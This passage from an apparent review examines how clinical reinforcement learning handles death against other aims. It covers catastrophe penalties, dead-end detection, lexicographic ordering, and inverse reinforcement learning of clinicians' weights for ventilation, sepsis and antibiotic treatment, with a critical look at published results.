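Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and H is the maximum number of steps from when a catastrophe becomes inevitable to when it occurs.

In a worked example, each step on a ventilator subtracts 1 point and every other step earns 0. With γ at 0.99 and H at 18 steps, C must exceed 1.20, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 120. Staying on a ventilator forever, the worst possible safe course, has a discounted total of −100. A penalty of 120 that arrives 18 steps later is also worth about −100 today, so any larger penalty makes the catastrophe worse than the worst safe course.

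The guarantee requires that the designer can list the catastrophic states, that a catastrophe follows within H steps of becoming inevitable, and that each action leads to one definite next state. Medicine does not meet the last condition. Patients in the ventilator example can die whichever option the doctor chooses, so no option is safe in the sense the proof requires.

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random outcomes in an appendix. An action counts as unsafe if the risk of an eventual catastrophe is at least p even with the best decisions afterward, and q is the minimum probability that the catastrophe then happens within H steps. Their formula for the penalty divides by qγ^H − p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so with discounting this divisor is negative, the inequality reverses, and the formula no longer gives a large enough penalty. The threshold itself also causes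 a problem. If p is 1 percent, a treatment with a risk of 0.999 percent counts as safe and one with 1.001 percent does not. Whatever the fixed penalty, two treatments on either side of the threshold can be so close in risk that a small difference in comfort outweighs the difference in expected penalty.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a bound for random outcomes without discounting:

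penalty = (r_max − r_min) × longest expected duration / smallest difference in risk

The last term is the smallest difference in the risk of catastrophe between any two policies. If waiting means ten days on the ventilator, early removal means eight, and their risks differ by 0.5 percentage points, the formula gives 1 × 10 / 0.005, or 2,000. *ROSARL* presents the bound as exact, but in this example any penalty above 2 / 0.005, or 400, makes waiting the better choice. The required penalty grows as the difference in risk shrinks. With a difference of 0.05 percentage points, the formula gives 20,000.

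Making such penalties larger can slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this in a simulated maze with a pool of lava. Thomas and colleagues saw a similar pattern with simulated robots, which had fewer accidents under a larger penalty but learned their tasks more slowly. The *ROSARL* algorithm adjusts its penalty as it learns by trial and error, including from its own accidents, and it could not learn this way on patients.

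A penalty above the threshold also produces a policy that minimizes the risk of death, however many ventilator days that requires. It therefore agrees with a policy that rewards survival alone and uses other aims only to break ties.

### Avoiding medical dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argue that records may show which treatments to avoid but are too limited to show which is best, so they don't try to find the best treatment. They define a dead-end as a state from which death is certain whatever treatment follows.

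To find dead-ends, they learn a separate value function, Q_D, from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The negative of Q_D is the risk of death after a given treatment if all later decisions minimize that risk. A patient is in a dead-end if Q_D is −1 for every treatment. A second value function, Q_R, is learned from a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 for everything else. If every stay ends in recovery or death, the true Q_R equals 1 + Q_D, so Q_R mainly serves to check the learned Q_D for errors.

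Q_D then caps how often a policy may choose a treatment:

probability of choosing treatment a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s,a)

If a treatment leads to death at least 80 percent of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. No other reward can raise this cap, so greater comfort can't offset a risk of death.

However, the cap barely affects decisions about rare deaths. In the ventilator example, the policy could still remove the ventilator early in up to 98.5 percent of cases. For the sickest patients, the rule can be impossible to follow. If all 25 treatments carry at least a 97 percent risk of death, their caps add up to at most 75 percent, but the probabilities of choosing them must add up to 100 percent.

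Fatemi and colleagues trained and tested the method on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They raised a red flag when the median treatment for a patient had a Q_D of −0.25 or lower and a Q_R of 0.75 or lower. The thresholds for a yellow flag were −0.15 and 0.85. They chose these thresholds to limit both missed deaths and false alarms. A red flag can therefore appear when the estimated risk of death under the median treatment is only 25 percent.

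The researchers oversampled deaths during training, so the estimates are not ordinary probabilities either. Each batch of 64 transitions included two extra that ended in death. If stays averaged 13 steps, fatal transitions were about five times as common in training as in the records, which would tend to raise the estimated risks.

Among patients who died, 32.6 percent had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors, so the flags clearly help predict death. But Fatemi and colleagues also say that 2.7 percent of the patients who died had entered an unavoidable dead-end up to 48 hours earlier, with a false positive rate of 0.2 percent. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If all of them had records that far back, about eight patients who died and five who survived would have been flagged. Because those five survived, many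 of the flagged states can't have been dead-ends.

The researchers also examined 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, 77 of whom survived. Estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. They were similar for survivors and non-survivors before the flag and diverged afterward. The treatments doctors gave had lower estimated values than the five best-rated options. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some deaths. Confounding could produce the same pattern if doctors gave riskier treatments to patients who were already getting worse for reasons not recorded in the data.

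#### Looking only at the worst outcomes

A treatment with a good average outcome can still carry a small chance of disaster. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the average with the conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With α at 0.1, a treatment's value is the average of the worst tenth of its outcomes.

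For a single outcome such as death, this changes less than it seems to. If a treatment has a 1.5 percent risk of death, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of that 1.5 percent plus another 8.5 percent in which the patient survives, so the average is −1.5/10, or −0.15. In general, the value is minus the risk divided by α, with a minimum of −1. If the estimates were exact, the method would rank treatments just as before, except that it would treat all risks of 10 percent or more as equal. Its main effect would be to set off the alarm at a lower risk. In a simple maze, the researchers used a threshold of −0.15 for the old method and −0.5 for the new one, with α at 0.1. With exact estimates, these thresholds correspond to risks of 15 and 5 percent, so one would expect the new method to set off the alarm earlier.

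In tests on 1,237 held-out sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, the new method gave warnings about ten hours earlier on average. It also flagged survivors earlier, which suggests that part of the gain comes from a more sensitive alarm. The area under the ROC curve, a fairer comparison, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Here it is the probability that the method rates a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. But Killian and colleagues had also added a penalty that lowers value estimates to guard against overestimating treatments the records do not support. Adding only this penalty to the old method raised the area to 0.77, as did estimating the full distribution of outcomes without the penalty. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better estimates.

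The user still has to choose α and the thresholds. Killian and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a hospital can decide how many false alarms it will accept to get earlier warnings.

### Ranking death above everything else

A lexicographic ordering compares options on the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Two treatments almost never have exactly the same risk of death, so under a strict ordering the other aims would almost never matter. A practical version needs a tolerance, below which differences in risk count as ties. In the ventilator example, the risks differ by 0.5 percentage points. A policy with a tolerance of 0.3 points would wait, while one with a tolerance of 1 point would remove the ventilator early to save two days.

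Supporters of a single reward see no need for a separate ordering. Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, cite the well-known counterexample that no single reward function can represent a strict lexicographic ordering of two continuous quantities. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a finite set of policies has a smallest nonzero difference in risk, so a large enough penalty reproduces the strict ordering.

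A tolerance can also make preferences circular. In an example with three treatments, A has a 1.0 percent risk of death and takes ten ventilator days, B has 1.4 percent and eight days, and C has 1.8 percent and six days. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, B beats A and C beats B, both on ventilator days. But A beats C on risk, because those two differ by 0.8 points, so no treatment is best. A designer can avoid the circle by first listing the treatments within 0.5 points of the lowest risk and then choosing the one with the fewest days, which gives B.

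#### Inferring the order from preferences

Hüyük and colleagues' method, LORI, infers the aims, their order and the tolerances from comparisons between pairs of options. For each aim i, with reward r, tolerance ε and a parameter α for how consistent the choices are, the probability that option x is significantly better than option y is

1 / (1 + exp(−α[r(x) − r(y) − ε]))

This probability is one-half when the difference equals the tolerance and higher when the difference is larger. If neither option is significantly better, the decision passes to the next aim. LORI then searches for the rewards and tolerances that make the observed choices most likely.

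The researchers first tested LORI on a simulated cancer treatment. The main aim was to keep the average white blood cell count above 5, and the secondary aim was to shrink the tumor. After learning from 1,000 comparisons, LORI predicted 92.4 percent of new ones correctly, compared with 89.1 percent for a method that infers a single reward. A policy trained on LORI's rewards beat the simulated clinicians in 71.5 percent of comparisons, while the single-reward policy did so in 65.7 percent and the optimal policy in 75.1 percent. The test favored LORI because the researchers generated the preferences with the same kind of model that LORI fits. When they generated the preferences from a single reward instead, LORI's advantage shrank.

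They also applied LORI to about 2.45 million comparisons implied by American liver allocations in 2019. The researchers treated each allocation as a preference for the recipient over the other patients waiting. They described each patient by need, based on how soon the patient would die without a transplant, and by benefit, the additional days of life the organ would provide.

The single-reward method inferred a fixed exchange rate of about 1.6 days of benefit for each day of need. LORI ranked need first, with a tolerance that works out to about 64 days, and then benefit, with a tolerance of about 34 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that a patient whose need is greater by more than 65 days is guaranteed the organ, however much more the other patient would benefit. But under their formula, when the difference is 100 days and the organ would help the other patient far more, the needier patient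 is preferred with a probability of only about 62 percent.

The inferred order matches the American system, which offers organs according to a score of how sick patients are and then lets clinicians refuse an offer and wait for a better match. LORI may therefore have recovered the allocation rules more than any clinician's values. Need and benefit are also both measured in days of life, so the result does not show how people weigh death against comfort.

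### The judgments that remain

Defenders of the weighted sum reply that limits and tolerances are value judgments too. Someone has to decide that 1.2 percent mortality is acceptable and 1.3 percent is not. A tolerance also implies exchange rates that are less consistent than those in a weighted sum. A tolerance of 0.5 percentage points permits an extra 0.4 points of mortality risk to save half a ventilator day per patient, or 125 days per death. It permits the same risk to save one hour per patient, or about ten days per death. But it rules out an extra 0.6 points to save a month per patient, or 5,000 days per death.

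Tolerances can also add up over a stay. If a policy accepts an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk at each of 13 decisions, the total increase is about 5 percentage points. A limit on the risk over the whole stay prevents this, so it is the better choice for patients who need many decisions.

The reply is right that these methods still require value judgments, but of a different kind. An ethics committee could debate a limit on mortality without agreeing on what a ventilator day is worth. The committee should also see the multiplier, because it might approve a limit of 5.8 percent but object to the implied trade-off of 40 ventilator days per death.

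Separating death from the other aims does not make the risk of death easier to estimate. Suppose a designer applies the 1.2 percent limit using records of 1,000 patients per option. Early removal has a true risk of 1.5 percent, but by chance it would appear to meet the limit in about 27 percent of data sets. Waiting has a true risk of 1.0 percent but would appear to exceed the limit in about 21 percent. Confounding could also make early removal appear to meet the limit, however many records there are.

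A limit avoids one weakness of the weighted sum. With a huge penalty, a single extra death in the records can decide between two very safe options. Under a limit, both options qualify and the choice depends on the days saved. A limit is less reliable when the true risk is close to it, so a cautious designer might demand proof that an option is safe enough. A study would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that waiting meets the 1.2 percent limit. With fewer records, a strict rule might allow neither option, although the doctor still has to choose one.

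## The view that weights should be inferred from clinicians' decisions

Someone has to choose a number for each penalty, limit and tolerance. Clinicians make the underlying trade-offs every day, but few could say how many ventilator days they would accept to prevent one death. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) point out in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* that guidelines list precise conditions for taking a patient off a ventilator but leave clinicians to rank those conditions from personal experience. Hospital records contain many thousands of these decisions, and supporters of inverse reinforcement learning want to infer the weights from them.

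In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) argue that interviews and surveys about clinicians' priorities miss the implicit side of clinical judgment. In *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) suggest that inferred weights could also show whether some clinicians treat a disease more aggressively than others.

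### From decisions to weights

Most IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, such as ventilator days and deaths. The ventilator example can illustrate how three methods infer the weights. In that example, early removal shortens ventilation from ten days to eight but raises the risk of death from 1.0 to 1.5 percent. Suppose that doctors remove the ventilator early in 80 percent of patients, so their patients average 8.4 ventilator days and 1.4 percent of them die. All calculations with these numbers are illustrative and omit discounting.

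#### Matching the doctors' averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that produces the same average features as an expert. Two policies with the same averages earn the same total reward whatever the weights are, because the total is each weight times its average. The version that Bica and colleagues use works as follows:

1. Calculate the doctors' averages from the records. Here they are 8.4 days and 0.014 deaths per patient.
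2. Start with some policy, such as always waiting, which averages 10 days and 0.010 deaths.
3. Set each weight to the doctors' average minus the policy's average. This gives −1.6 for a ventilator day and +0.004 for a death.
4. Find the best policy for those weights. Here it is to remove the ventilator early in every patient, which averages 8 days and 0.015 deaths.
5. Repeat until some mixture of these policies comes close to the doctors' averages. Early removal in 80 percent of patients matches them exactly, so the search stops.

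The algorithm returns the weights that produced the single policy closest to the doctors', which here is early removal for everyone. Those weights give a small bonus for each death, although the doctors did not want deaths. More of their patients died than would have under a policy of always waiting because the doctors accepted some risk to save ventilator days. The weights are therefore a poor guide to what the doctors value, even though the mixture of policies still copies the doctors perfectly.

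Rare events also have little influence on when the search stops. A policy within 0.1 of the doctors' averages could differ from them by a tenth of a ventilator day or by ten percentage points of mortality. A designer could multiply deaths by a large factor before matching, but choosing the factor requires judging how bad death is.

#### Maximum entropy

Many policies can match the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by entropy, a measure of unpredictability. They pick the most unpredictable distribution of patient courses that still matches, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the averages. Bovenzi and colleagues write the objective as

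maximize H(p) − λ(E_p[φ] − E_records[φ])

where H(p) is the entropy of the model's courses, φ stands for the features, and the second term keeps the model's averages close to those in the records. In the simplest case, the solution makes the probability of each course proportional to exp(total reward). The algorithm starts with a guess at the weights, predicts how often each course would occur and compares the predicted averages with the recorded ones. It then raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the records than in the predictions, lowers the others, and repeats.

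In the example, doctors choose early removal four times as often as waiting, so the reward for early removal must be higher by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. If a ventilator day subtracts 1 point and a death subtracts D points, then 2 − 0.005D = 1.39, and D is about 123. An analyst using this method would conclude that doctors treat one death as equivalent to about 123 ventilator days.

This result depends heavily on the penalty assumed for a ventilator day. If doctors removed the ventilator early in 90 percent of patients, the same calculation would give a D of −39, which is a bonus for death. A gain of two points is too small to explain such consistent choices, so the method attributes the rest to that bonus.

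#### Bayesian IRL

The Bayesian method, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives a probability for every possible reward function instead of a single best one. It assumes that doctors usually choose the better treatment but sometimes don't. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the chance that a doctor chooses treatment a in state s, if the reward function is R, is proportional to

exp(αQ\*(s,a,R))

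Here Q\* is the expected return if every later decision is the best one for R, and α measures how consistently doctors choose the better option. They choose at random when α is zero and almost never choose the worse treatment when α is very large. Multiplying the probabilities of all the recorded decisions gives the likelihood of the records under R. The method then multiplies this likelihood by a prior, which is how plausible R seemed beforehand, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

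Suppose that doctors remove the ventilator early in eight of ten patients and that three values of D seemed equally plausible beforehand.

| D | Advantage of early removal | Chance of early removal if α = 1 | Probability of this D if α = 1 | Probability of this D if α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +1.85 | 86% | 85% | 55% |
| 400 | 0 | 50% | 15% | 33% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 5% | almost 0 | 12% |

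These ten decisions practically rule out a D of 1,000 if α is 1, but not if α is 0.1, because doctors who choose that inconsistently could easily have picked the worse option eight times.

With seven weights instead of one, an algorithm cannot try every combination, so it takes a random walk, changing the weights slightly and recalculating Q\* each time. It tends to keep changes that make the recorded decisions more probable. Each step requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and errors in Q\* also distort the weights.

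All three methods assume that clinicians' decisions are close to the best available. Learning from comparisons between courses of treatment relaxes this assumption, as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes.

### Seven weights for ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues applied these ideas to patients on ventilators. They began with 8,860 adult admissions in MIMIC-III and excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged from the hospital. They then kept only patients sedated with propofol, which left 566 admissions for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the policy decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator and chooses one of four levels of propofol.

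They first tried Abbeel and Ng's method, but the policy never converged. They attribute this to features that depend on the length of a stay and on how often a patient goes on and off the ventilator. Because these features also reflect bed shortages, personal treatment styles and the patient's condition, they did not distinguish expert decisions from others. Bayesian IRL converged to the weights in this table. Each weight had to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1.

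| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, respiratory rate and blood pH within range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for a change of more than 20 percent in one of these | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for each oxygen-related condition not met while off the ventilator | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
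| Penalty for putting the patient back on | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stable vital signs and about the cost of each additional hour on the ventilator. The second conclusion depends on the sign of the sixth term in their reward formula. They describe this term as a cost, but the formula adds it to the reward. If they ran the formula as printed, the largest of the seven weights rewards keeping patients on the ventilator. The algorithm could not have corrected the sign, because it did not allow negative weights.

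Their results suggest that they ran it as printed. They compared the inferred weights with equal weights of one-seventh and with three random sets, and measured how often each policy chose the same action as the doctors.

| Weights | Both decisions | Ventilator | Sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random, first set | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
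| Random, second set | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random, third set | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

In the three random sets, the weight for a step on the ventilator is smaller than the weight for a step off it. Under the printed formula, a policy with those weights should take patients off the ventilator too readily, which would explain the low agreement. With inferred or equal weights, a step on the ventilator is rewarded at least as much as a step off it, and agreement is almost perfect. If the sixth term were a penalty, all five sets of weights would favor taking patients off, and the jump in agreement from 46 to 99.6 percent would be hard to explain. The weight of 0.28 may therefore reflect only that patients on a ventilator usually stay on it for the next ten minutes.

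The weight for vital signs has a similar problem. The formula measures how far each vital sign is from its limits in that sign's own units, and even a dangerous change in pH is numerically small. With a range of 7.3 to 7.45, a fall in pH from a normal 7.4 to a life-threatening 7.0 lowers this part of the reward by about 0.001 before weighting. A heart rate well outside its range lowers it by about 1. Unless the researchers rescaled pH first, which they do not mention, the weight of 0.26 applies almost entirely to heart rate and respiratory rate.

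The 99.7 percent agreement on ventilation is also a poor measure of how the policy handles the decisions that matter most. The test data contain about 1,065 ten-minute steps per admission, so the policy disagreed with doctors about three times in each. A rule that never changed whether a patient was on the ventilator might agree about as often, because doctors may put a patient on or take one off just a few times in a stay. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) makes the same point about sepsis, where most decisions concern stable patients who would do about as well under any reasonable treatment. Its method gives more weight to decisions that seem to have affected whether a patient went into shock, and to those on which expert and non-expert clinicians differ.

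For sedation, the inferred weights did only 0.1 percentage points better than one of the random sets. None of the seven terms includes sedation, so a dose can affect the reward only through its effects on breathing, vital signs and time on the ventilator. Across both decisions, the inferred weights did 0.4 percentage points better than equal weights, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps. Yu and colleagues report no confidence interval for this difference.

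The policy also agreed least with the care that Yu and colleagues defined as expert, which was a single period on the ventilator with successful breathing trials. Agreement on sedation was 44.5 percent for those patients and 63.4 percent for patients who went on the ventilator more than once. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. Equal weights gave almost the same figures, 44.4 and 62.8 percent, so the difference probably comes more from the patients than from the inferred reward.

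This reward has no weight for death, and Yu and colleagues excluded patients who died in the hospital because many deaths have causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation. Without deaths in the data, a penalty of 10 points per death and a penalty of 10,000 would both add up to zero. The doctors surely had the risk of death in mind when they decided to wait. An algorithm with no information about this risk has to attribute their caution to other terms, such as the reward for staying on the ventilator.

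### Antibiotics and the effects doctors expect

Bica and colleagues define the reward by what a doctor might expect each treatment to do. A separate model uses the patient's history to predict the next measurements under every available treatment, including those the patient did not receive. The reward is a weighted sum of these predictions, and the algorithm finds the weights by matching averages. For example, a much larger weight on shrinking a tumor than on avoiding side effects describes aggressive treatment.

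They first tested the method on simulated doctors with known weights, so they could check the inferred weights against the true ones, which is impossible with real doctors. The simulation produced 10,000 patient courses under a reward that weighted tumor size at −0.3 and side effects at −0.7. Over ten runs, their method recovered these weights better than two similar methods. Its policy agreed with the simulated doctors on 81.8 percent of decisions, compared with 77.8 percent for the next best method. Because the simulated doctors maximized a weighted sum of the two effects, the test does not show how well the method works for doctors who make decisions differently.

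Bica and colleagues then applied their method to 6,631 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. Lowering temperature had the highest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The method was again judged by how often it agreed with doctors, which was 83.4 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 to 77.5 percent for the other methods. They note that the weights fit medical guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count are signs of infection. They describe no reward term for death.

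Fever and white cell count may be high on the list because doctors use them to decide when to treat. Doctors give antibiotics to cure an infection, and a falling temperature is a sign that the drugs are working. A policy trained on these weights would also be rewarded for giving a drug that lowered the fever but left the infection untouched. Bica and colleagues say they aim only to describe how doctors effectively behave, and the weights are safer for that purpose than as a goal for a new policy.

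Confounding could also distort the predicted effects of antibiotics, and with them the weights.

### Sepsis weights judged by mortality

Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, used deaths to choose what to reward. They studied 14,012 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, 14.5 percent of whom died. A decision-tree method first identified the two measurements most important for predicting death: oxygen pressure in the blood and prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. They combined changes in these with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and a quicker version of SOFA. Bayesian IRL then set the weights while a neural network learned doses of fluid and vasopressor.

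The reward therefore has no term for death, but Yu and Huang used mortality to help choose two of its terms. They tried seven combinations and estimated mortality under each learned policy.

| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |
| SOFA and quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
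| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |

The best policy has an estimated mortality 3.2 percentage points below the clinicians', but it is the best of seven attempts. The researchers estimated each policy's return and converted it to mortality using the relationship between return and death in past patients. Confounding could explain that relationship, so a higher return would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. If each return is in the units of its own reward function, a single conversion curve cannot be right for all seven policies.

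A low estimated mortality would also be an odd sign that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) had succeeded. The method assumes that doctors nearly maximize the inferred reward, so a policy that maximizes it should treat patients much as doctors do. The learned policies generally recommended 40 percent less fluid and 35 percent less vasopressor than doctors gave. Either the doctors were far from optimal by that reward, which undermines the inference, or they were pursuing a different reward from the one inferred.

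The paper does not list the weights, which might have helped to decide. Their signs determine even the direction of some rewards. The formulas count both a fall in SOFA and a rise in lactate as positive, so a positive weight on lactate would reward treatment when the patient gets worse.

### Doctors' mistakes or missing information

Doctors often treat patients with similar records differently, so no single reward function can explain all of their decisions. Researchers disagree about what this variation means. Bovenzi and colleagues treat part of it as error. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and grouped the measurements in each data set into 200 states. Maximum-entropy IRL then gave each state a reward between −1 and 1. Their method has three stages:

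1. Infer a reward function from all patients.
2. Score each patient's course by how far the doctors' choices fell short of the best choices under that reward, and drop the worst-scoring half.
3. Infer the reward function again from the remaining half.

They also tried keeping 20 and 80 percent of courses and report the same general pattern. They reason that a course with a few recognizable mistakes is likely to contain others that are harder to recognize.

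A course with one grave mistake can still score well, because the score depends on the average shortfall per step. In an example with two ten-step courses, one falls 0.1 short at every step, while the other falls 0.9 short at one step and is perfect at the rest. Their average shortfalls are 0.10 and 0.09, so the course with the grave mistake gets the better score. A treatment whose benefits come later can also look like an error, because the shortfall depends only on the expected reward in the next state.

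This reward has no term for death either. Bovenzi and colleagues judge success partly by whether the best-rated states look healthier after the second round. For sepsis, inspired oxygen concentration in the 25 best-rated states averaged 97 percent before pruning and 100 percent afterward. Ordinary air contains 21 percent oxygen, and patients who need pure oxygen are usually very ill. The worst-rated states also averaged above 90 percent, so this may be a problem with the data, but these rewards are hard to read as a description of what doctors want.

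The objection to this method is that it treats consensus as the standard of correctness. If most doctors gave too much fluid, the method would count a minority who gave less as mistaken and remove their patients from the data in the second round. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may not have a clear consensus and that a poor first model could discard useful records. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) rejects the wider practice of treating departures from a learned policy as clinicians' errors. It proposes that a system should learn from clinicians when they override its recommendations.

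Bovenzi and colleagues' own data give the objection some support. Patients whose courses were pruned did not die in the hospital at a statistically significantly different rate from those whose courses were kept (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). If the pruned courses contained more harmful mistakes, one might expect more deaths among them. The researchers reply that death is only one outcome and that length of stay or a return to normal vital signs may be more informative.

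The researchers also found that Black patients with low blood pressure would gain an average of 0.0098 more reward from consensus treatment than White patients would. The paper's introduction reports this difference for sepsis patients, but its results and discussion report it for patients with low blood pressure. The researchers see it as a possible sign of unequal care. Because the gain is measured in units of the inferred reward, it shows that Black patients' treatment differed more from the consensus, but it doesn't by itself show that they had worse outcomes.

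Benac and Doshi-Velez, who took part in the pruning study, have since explored the opposite explanation. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) assumes that doctors are nearly optimal and estimates how much information would have to be missing from the records to explain their decisions. Suppose doctors always give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

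Their method first infers one reward function for all patients. It then keeps that function fixed and, for each patient's stay, adds the smallest adjustments that would make the recorded decisions look nearly optimal. Larger adjustments suggest that more information is missing. In a cancer simulation, hiding more of the measurements raised the average adjustment from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65, as expected.

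They then applied it to hourly decisions about low blood pressure in MIMIC-IV, where doctors could give vasopressors, fluid, both or neither.

| Information available to the model | Agreement with ordinary IRL | Agreement with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

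The rise from 63.2 to 89.4 percent does not show that the method has found the doctors' true reward, because the algorithm fits up to 120 numbers for each stay to the decisions made in that stay. Even a model given only the time reaches 90 percent this way. The size of the adjustments is more informative, and it falls by more than half when the model is given all the measurements.

The ordinary method's agreement is only 8 percentage points higher with the 14 measurements than with time alone. Either the records omit much of what doctors respond to, or doctors differ in ways that have little to do with the patient. The method cannot distinguish these explanations because it assumes the first. Benac and colleagues describe no term for death, and they judge the method by agreement and the size of the adjustments.

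Earlier, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) also tried to infer clinicians' goals from their treatment of low blood pressure. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) describes their method as an adversarial form of IRL that aimed to make the inferred reward more robust. In adversarial methods, one model imitates the clinicians while another learns to tell the imitation from the real decisions, and the second model's output serves as the reward.

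### Inferring limits and specifying death

Doctors' decisions might also reveal the limits they follow. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, take the reward from earlier studies and infer only the constraints. Their model assigns a higher probability to courses of treatment that earn more reward, and zero probability to any that break a constraint. When doctors consistently avoid a dose that would earn more reward, the algorithm infers that a constraint forbids it.

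A model trained to imitate doctors generates courses of treatment that may be unsafe, and a neural network learns to assign costs that separate these from the courses doctors actually gave. The costs depend on the patient's whole history, because doctors may treat two patients with the same current measurements differently. A second algorithm then learns a policy under constraints based on these costs.

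Fang and colleagues wanted to prevent extreme doses. In sepsis records, doctors gave more than 0.75 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute 2.27 percent of the time, while an unconstrained policy recommended this 7.44 percent of the time. That policy also changed the dose by more than 0.75 between steps 21 percent of the time, compared with 2.45 percent for doctors. They report that their constraints reduced the probability of both behaviors to zero. If the constraints used the same thresholds, the policy is stricter than the doctors it learned from, and some of the doctors' high doses may have been necessary.

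They also measured success by survival among patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. They selected equal numbers of patients who lived and died, ranked them by the difference between the recommended and actual doses, and calculated the share of survivors in the half with the smallest differences. The constrained policy improved this measure by 8.85 percent over the unconstrained one. As with the AI Clinician, agreement with the doses that survivors received is weak evidence, because sicker patients receive larger doses.

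The algorithm does not infer a value for death, so any such value comes from the designers of the earlier rewards. If they set it too low, the algorithm may represent the doctors' extra caution as a constraint. The inferred constraints therefore depend on the same kind of numbers that IRL was supposed to replace.

Jeong and colleagues planned to compare how doctors treat different groups of sepsis patients, using 9,306 admissions from MIMIC-IV and records of 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England. They chose the terms of their reward themselves. It penalizes death and dangerously high or low blood pressure, and gives points for a mean blood pressure between 60 and 80 mmHg.

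The results they report come from behavioral cloning, which copies doctors' choices without inferring a reward. The resulting policy predicted categories of fluid and vasopressor doses with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. A model can predict doses that well without estimating how much doctors would give up to prevent a death.

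## The view that clinicians and patients should be asked

Clinicians' decisions depend on more than their values. A patient may stay on a ventilator overnight because fewer staff are on duty, because the unit's protocol schedules breathing trials for the morning, or because the clinician has always done it that way. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a preference for ventilation in all three cases. Supporters of a more direct approach would ask clinicians and patients what they value.

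Asking also lets patients express their own values, which may differ from their doctors'. Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, give the example of epilepsy drugs, which prevent seizures but can make people drowsy and distractible. A college student in a city might accept a higher risk of seizures, and give up driving, to think clearly. After moving to the suburbs, the same student might accept the side effects to be able to drive. The student's illness could be the same in both places, so medical records alone would not explain the change.

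### From comparisons to rewards

Few people can say how many points a death should subtract, but most can say which of two patients did better. The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into numbers. It assumes that each patient's course has a total reward, R, and that the chance of a rater preferring course A to course B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

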